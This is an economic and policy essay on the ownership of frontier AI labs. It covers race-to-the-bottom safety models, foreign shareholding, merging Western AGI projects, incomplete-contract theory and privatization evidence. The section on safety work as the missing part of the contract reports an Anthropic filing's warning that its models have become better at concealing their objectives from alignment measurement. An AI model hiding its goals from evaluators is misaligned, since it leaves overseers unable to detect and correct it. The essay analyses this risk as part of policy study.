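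*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If this value is greater than 1, all the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both increase the denominator, which lowers safety. A larger *µ* raises safety, because cutting corners helps less when skill matters more.

The table gives the chance of a disaster when *µ* = 1, using the paper's formulas for three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
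|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. Teams have a reason to gamble if they know they are weak, and to hurry if they are leading and see a rival close behind. Disclosure by listed companies could therefore make a race more dangerous, even though it helps investors and the public hold the companies to account. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, as in the rows with enmity of 0.5.

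Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With *µ* = 6 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The paper is useful mainly for showing that an owner could try to change the number of racers, their hostility to each other and what they know. Its percentages are not forecasts, because in reality teams dislike some rivals more than others, a race has many stages, and customers may avoid a company whose products are unsafe.

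### Would owning shares make China stop?

Bostrom cites this model to support letting foreign powers invest, but the model contains no shareholders, so any estimate of their effect is an inference from its formula. Shares can reduce enmity only to the extent that a rival fears losing money.

Suppose the United States and China each have one team, with enmity of 1, and that 30% of this enmity is about money. If Chinese funds own 20% of the American firm, they recover a fifth of the financial loss, and China's enmity falls by 6% to 0.94. The model requires equal enmity on both sides, so suppose American enmity falls by the same amount. With no information and *µ* = 1, the chance of a disaster falls from 50% to 47%. Even if the enmity were entirely about money, the chance would fall only to 37.5%.

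If the United States had a single developer, China's withdrawal would matter far more than a softer attitude, because only one team would be left and the risk from racing would disappear. With five equally hostile American firms, China's withdrawal would reduce the risk only from 83% to 80%.

There is little reason to expect China to stop competing in AI just because its funds own shares in foreign AI firms. In 2003, it agreed to put €200 million into Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. European governments excluded it from the security-related parts, and China expanded its own BeiDou system into a global competitor. China might have done so anyway for military reasons, but those reasons also apply to AI. In carmaking, Chinese state companies have owned about half of joint ventures with Volkswagen and General Motors for decades, and China still built up its own brands.

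China would also need American reviewers of foreign investment to approve a large voting stake. The shares would be worth least in a war, the situation China fears most, because Washington could confiscate them.

Bostrom concedes that shares would not stop China today, but says they could matter more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of human extinction. A great power might then slow down and rely on the shared project. That is plausible, but fear of extinction would be the main reason to slow down, while the shares would make it easier to accept second place.

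Foreign shareholding might discourage sabotage more than it discourages racing. A Chinese stake of 20% in a company worth $1.5 trillion would be worth $300 billion, so an attack that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost China $30 billion. A government might accept that loss to prevent a rival's military dominance, but perhaps not for a minor advantage. If the company were replaced by a purely American state project, China would have no stake to lose.

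### One Western project or several

Many arguments for a national or multi-government project assume that it would replace competing labs. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who both worked on the study of AI-enabled coups, examine whether merging the Western projects would be good or bad. They call the piece a rough note and consider the answer very unclear, but their best guess is that merging would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

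A single project might find it easier to keep secrets, because it would have fewer security systems to defend, more money for each and closer help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign states might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than all the separate labs combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think merging is more likely to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

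A merger would end competition among Western firms, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could slow the firms without merging them, and rival firms have reasons to expose one another's safety failures. The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause development. But China might respond by merging its own firms, stealing more aggressively or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the Western project, and if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to justify a pause.

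Their reasoning is inconclusive because it depends on how well a government can protect several labs at once. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the United States could protect several, but they say they are not security experts and that their conclusion could change if only a single project could be made secure enough. Neither of the autumn incidents is known to have exposed any weights, so they don't resolve the question either.

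They also suggest two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share near-frontier models with private companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, separate firms could continue developing models but would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. The first would leave the most valuable weights in fewer places. The second would keep several independent developers, but each would have to be secure enough to resist the same foreign spies.

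## Comparing the models on efficiency

A central project that did the initial training for every Western firm would have to fund that training and keep up with private companies that together spend more in a year than the whole Apollo program cost. An efficient owner has to raise money on that scale, spend it well and produce models that are safe to use.

### Who can raise the money

Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The year's total is nearly three times that of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The table compares these plans with some public spending, with the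 older projects in today's money.

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US defense budget | About $1 trillion | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Capital spending by the four firms | $720–740 billion | 2026 |
| Apollo program | About $300 billion | 1960–1973 |
| Anthropic's listing and private placement, after fees | About $117 billion | November 2026 |
| Manhattan Project | About $30 billion | 1942–1946 |

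The comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because Amazon also builds warehouses and all four firms use some of their computers for things other than frontier AI. The American economy was also much smaller during the two government projects, each of which cost about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. The same share today would be about $120 billion a year, a sixth of what the four firms plan to spend. A government willing to spend on Apollo's scale could therefore afford one leading lab but not replace the whole industry's investment.

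Anthropic's listing shows that investors will pay for shares that give them little power. The company raised the $117 billion by issuing about 1.4 billion new shares, by its own figures, or only about 8% of its stock. An unusual ownership structure therefore need not deter investors when demand is strong. In a weaker market, investors could ask for more, as OpenAI's investors did in 2024 when they made their funding conditional on a restructuring.

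A government can borrow more than any company, but legislators have to keep voting for the money. In 1993 Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion and digging more than 14 miles of tunnel. A national AI project would have the same weakness, because computing contracts run for many years and Congress sets most budgets annually. A project shared by several governments would depend on several legislatures for continued funding.

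Companies also cannot always get capacity as soon as they can pay for it. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. A government could use compulsory orders to get chips for its own project first, but this would delay everyone else waiting for them.

### When private owners cut too much

An owner that can raise the money may still spend it on the wrong things. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) sets out the best-known theory of when a government should leave work to private owners.

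In the model, a government and a manager agree on a basic service at a fixed price. They cannot foresee every situation, so the contract leaves gaps. The manager then puts effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*), and effort *i* into improving the service, which produces a benefit of *β*(*i*) after deducting the improvement's running costs. Neither breaks the contract, and no court can measure the results. Whoever owns the facility, such as a prison or a laboratory, decides on anything the contract does not cover.

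A private manager owns the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone, keeping the whole saving while the public suffers the loss of quality. But the manager has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and the two split the gain equally.

A public employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of ideas. The employee and the government bargain over the saving minus the harm, so the employee has no reason to pursue a cut that does more harm than it saves. But the employee gets at most half of any gain. The government can replace the employee and still use some of the ideas, so if *λ* is the fraction of the gain that depends on keeping the employee, the employee receives *λ*/2 of the gain.

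Each manager keeps working until another dollar of effort brings in just one more dollar. In the table, a prime mark means the gain from one more dollar of effort.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 | *β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Private owner | *c*′(*e*) = 1 | ½ *β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Public employee | (*λ*/2) × [*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1 | (*λ*/2) × *β*′(*i*) = 1 |

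The private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The public employee does too little of both, and improves quality less than the private owner unless *λ* is 1. State ownership is clearly better when the harm from cost cuts is almost as large as the savings and either quality innovation matters little or public employees are nearly irreplaceable.

This example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, to show how the balance shifts. Suppose effort *e* on cutting costs saves 20√*e* and *λ* is ½. Effort *i* on quality is worth 10√*i* where innovation matters little and 40√*i* where it matters a lot. In both cases, the private owner spends $100 million on cutting costs and saves $200 million. If each dollar saved does 90 cents of damage, the public loses $180 million. Subtracting that loss and the $100 million spent from the savings leaves society $80 million worse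 off.

| Damage per dollar saved | Value of innovation | Society's gain, private owner | Society's gain, state owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | Low | 99 | 46 |
| $0.90 | Low | −61 | 11 |
| $0.10 | High | 380 | 210 |
| $0.90 | High | 220 | 175 |
| $2.00 | High | 0 | 175 |

Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from cost cuts never exceeds the savings, so the last row goes beyond their model, though they note that this case is easy to analyze. When innovation is valuable, private ownership remains better in this example until each dollar saved causes about $1.13 of damage, and state ownership is better beyond that point.

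### Safety work as the missing part of the contract

Hart and colleagues favor private ownership for making weapons, because a buyer can test whether a weapon performs as promised and innovation is very valuable. They lean toward public ownership for prisons. In a comparison of three Tennessee prisons over 15 months, the private one reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the two public ones, although the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. At a private immigration detention center in New Jersey, the contractor hired guards who had guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract allowed. After a riot in 1995, the government also found that the contractor had broken its promises on training, which officials had failed to enforce.

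AI safety work resembles guarding prisoners more than building weapons, because its quality is hard to specify in a contract. A contract can require a lab to run a list of tests, but not to find dangers that nobody has thought of. Staff can shorten an investigation or accept a convenient explanation without breaking any rule. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The quality that matters most could therefore become harder to write into a contract as the models improve.

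Making the company pay for any harm would give it a reason to be careful even in situations the contract doesn't address. But Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A company cannot pay for damage larger than its assets, so its owners would still ignore the harm beyond that amount.

These dangers favor state ownership, but AI innovation is also extremely valuable, which favors private ownership. Health care is the closest case in the paper, since innovation and harmful cost-cutting both matter greatly and patients often cannot judge the quality of their treatment. Hart and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about it. With AI, even well-informed customers would not solve the problem, because the victims of an engineered disease or a cyberattack may never have bought the product.

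The need to control dangerous equipment is another argument for state control. Hart and colleagues oppose privatizing the armed forces partly because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but might have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private contractor. By then it could be too late, and the same is true of a very powerful AI.

Better measurement would strengthen the case for private ownership. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another kind of incomplete contract, so a reliable test for hidden objectives in AI systems would let a regulator forbid a cost cut it previously could not detect. Without such tests, a license can cover only what inspectors can check.

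The owner's motives also matter. The model assumes a private owner who cares only about money, but it extends easily to one who gives the public's losses half the weight of their own profits. In the numerical example, such an owner would raise society's gain from $220 million to $281 million when each dollar saved does 90 cents of damage. If each dollar saved does $2 of damage, the owner would make no harmful cuts, and society would gain $300 million. In both cases, society gains more than it would under state ownership. This is the economic case for putting a foundation or trust in control of a private lab, but it holds only if the directors can see the cuts and are willing to stop them.

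The case for state ownership also depends on officials' motives, because the basic model assumes an official who wants what is best for society. But at America's government-owned nuclear weapons plants, officials put production first, and secrecy kept critics out. The Energy Department now expects cleaning up and managing the waste to cost more than $500 billion. A government that wanted a military AI model quickly could also cut safety work, and people outside the project might not know.

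Hart and colleagues also argue that corrupt politicians privatize too much, because contractors will pay bribes for valuable contracts. Politicians who reward their supporters with jobs keep too much work in the public sector. An AI company has enough money to make bribery a serious danger. Political hiring is a smaller one, since a lab employs few people for its size.

### Evidence from privatized and partly state-owned firms

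In *From State to Market* (2001), a review of research on privatization, William Megginson and Jeffry Netter concluded that private firms are more efficient and profitable than comparable state firms. Many of the studies compare a company's results in the three years before its sale with the three years after. In 1994, Megginson, Robert Nash and Matthias van Randenborgh made this comparison for 61 companies in 18 countries. They found that after privatization, average profit rose from 5.5% to 8% of sales, sales per employee rose by 11%, and employment also grew.

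Profits can also rise at the expense of workers and customers. Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes (1999) compared 218 privatized Mexican companies with private firms in the same industries. Operating profit as a share of sales rose by 24 percentage points after privatization. They attributed 57% of the gain to productivity, 33% to a transfer from laid-off workers and 10% to higher prices.

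Before-and-after comparisons overstate the benefits of privatization if governments sell their best companies first. To avoid this, David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy (2006) followed thousands of formerly state-owned manufacturers over many years and allowed for their earlier performance. Privatization raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, but lowered it by about 3% in Russia. Sales to foreign owners raised productivity by 18% to 35%. Holger Mühlenkamp (2015) reassessed the studies Megginson and Netter had surveyed and disputed their general conclusion. Private ownership often helps, but the effect depends on who buys the company and on the country's institutions.

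Evidence on partial state ownership is mixed. Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining (1989) studied the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States and found that those with mixed ownership did substantially worse than private ones and no better than fully state-owned ones. Nandini Gupta (2005) found that Indian state companies became more profitable and productive after the government sold minority stakes, even though it kept control. She argued that owners can use a share price to judge how well managers are doing. A company that is already listed would not gain this benefit when the state buys a small stake.

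### Companies that foundations own

Danish foundations control several large companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. These companies are a better comparison for OpenAI than a privatized telephone company is. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and several colleagues, reported that such companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer.

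Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company's management. Companies performed better when the two were more separate. This is a correlation, and a foundation may keep its distance because the company is already doing well. Still, the finding is evidence against OpenAI's claim that sharing directors between its boards improves governance.

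Foundations can also be demanding owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's stock but 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the chairman and six other directors announced they would leave, after the foundation demanded faster changes to the board. The company had been losing ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs. The foundation used its power to improve the business, so the case does not show that a foundation would accept a large loss for the public's sake.

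None of this research applies fully to a frontier lab. Most of the privatized firms made familiar products in industries with established measures of success. A Danish founder typically gave the foundation a profitable company that could pay for its own growth, while OpenAI needs outside capital so often that its foundation's stake keeps shrinking. The studies also measured profit, productivity and survival. A lab that dismissed its safety staff would look more efficient because its sales per employee would rise.

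After American states reformed their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies with a stronger profit motive. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these reactors with the unsold ones and found that safety improved after the sales. An unsafe reactor often has to shut down, which costs its owner money, and federal inspectors work at every plant. Private incentives can therefore support safety when accidents are costly to the owner and a strong regulator is watching. AI labs do not yet have such a regulator, and a model can keep earning money while its faults stay hidden.

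### Duplicated work and lost rivalry

Competing labs repeat much of one another's work. Schneier and Sanders want public labs partly because cooperation would end what they call "perpetually dueling training runs" and reduce the environmental impact. A single project could also give every researcher access to the same safety findings, which competing firms may keep secret.

Much of the industry's spending would remain after a merger, however. One large company would need about as many data centers to handle the same customers' requests, so any savings would come mainly from research and training.

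Repeated research can also be worth paying for when nobody knows which method will work. If five teams each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If all five use the same method and fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 30%. Schneier and Sanders think the best models are very similar, which suggests that the labs' methods overlap a lot.

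A single project can also fund several methods. The Manhattan Project developed three ways of enriching uranium and also made plutonium, because its leaders did not know which method would succeed. But this depends on a director who keeps funding ideas that look unpromising, and researchers who disagree with the director cannot take their ideas to a competitor.

In 2014, NASA hired two companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, as insurance in case one failed. Boeing's contract was worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX's up to $2.6 billion. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing first did so in 2024, but its capsule came back empty because of technical faults. If NASA had saved money by choosing only Boeing, the more experienced company, it would have depended on Russian rockets for years longer.

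Competition can improve state firms as well. Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen (1980) compared Canada's two large railroads, one state-owned and one private, which competed for much of the same traffic. The state railroad was less productive at first but caught up. A government could therefore keep some of the benefit of competition by running two AI labs, or one that competed with private firms. The drawback is that the labs would still be racing, which would give each a reason to skimp on safety.

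### Soft budgets and early releases

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a firm that expects the state to cover its losses. Managers of such a firm have less reason to control costs or abandon failed work. NASA's Space Launch System is a recent example. Congress ordered the rocket in 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. NASA's inspector general estimated that each early flight would cost $4.1 billion, including the capsule and ground systems.

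Bond prices suggest that lenders see both a risk and a benefit in state ownership. Ginka Borisova and colleagues, in *Government Ownership and the Cost of Debt* (2015), examined corporate bonds from 43 countries. Companies with government shareholders generally paid more to borrow, which the researchers attributed to politicians distorting investment. During financial crises they paid less, because lenders expected a rescue. A private AI firm could also have a soft budget if investors thought it too important to fail.

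Private investors, by contrast, can push firms to spend less on anything that does not pay off quickly. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 finance executives, and about 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety research would be easy to cut for the same reason. Shai Bernstein (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so but withdrew. After listing, companies produced inventions that were less original and lost some of their best inventors, although they also hired new ones and bought technology from others.

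Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Expectations are already high. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 was "not good growth", even though revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion.

Anthropic has some protection from this pressure. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, though this advantage may fade as the company ages if earlier research on unequal votes is a guide. The company also had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's figures, and the new money brought the total to nearly $250 billion. That is about three and a half times the commitments that Zinner reports as due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic could afford to delay a model for several months,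 but a longer pause would make it harder to meet its later commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Competitors may put more pressure on an AI lab to move quickly than its shareholders do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, and it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Even a foundation or trust that didn't seek profit would have to take that threat seriously, because a lab that falls far behind loses customers, staff and influence over how others build AI.

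State projects can also face pressure to meet deadlines, even when no investor is pushing them. In January 1986, NASA was struggling to keep to an ambitious flight schedule when engineers at one of its contractors warned that cold weather could damage seals on the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Managers at NASA and the contractor went ahead with the launch, and all seven crew members died.
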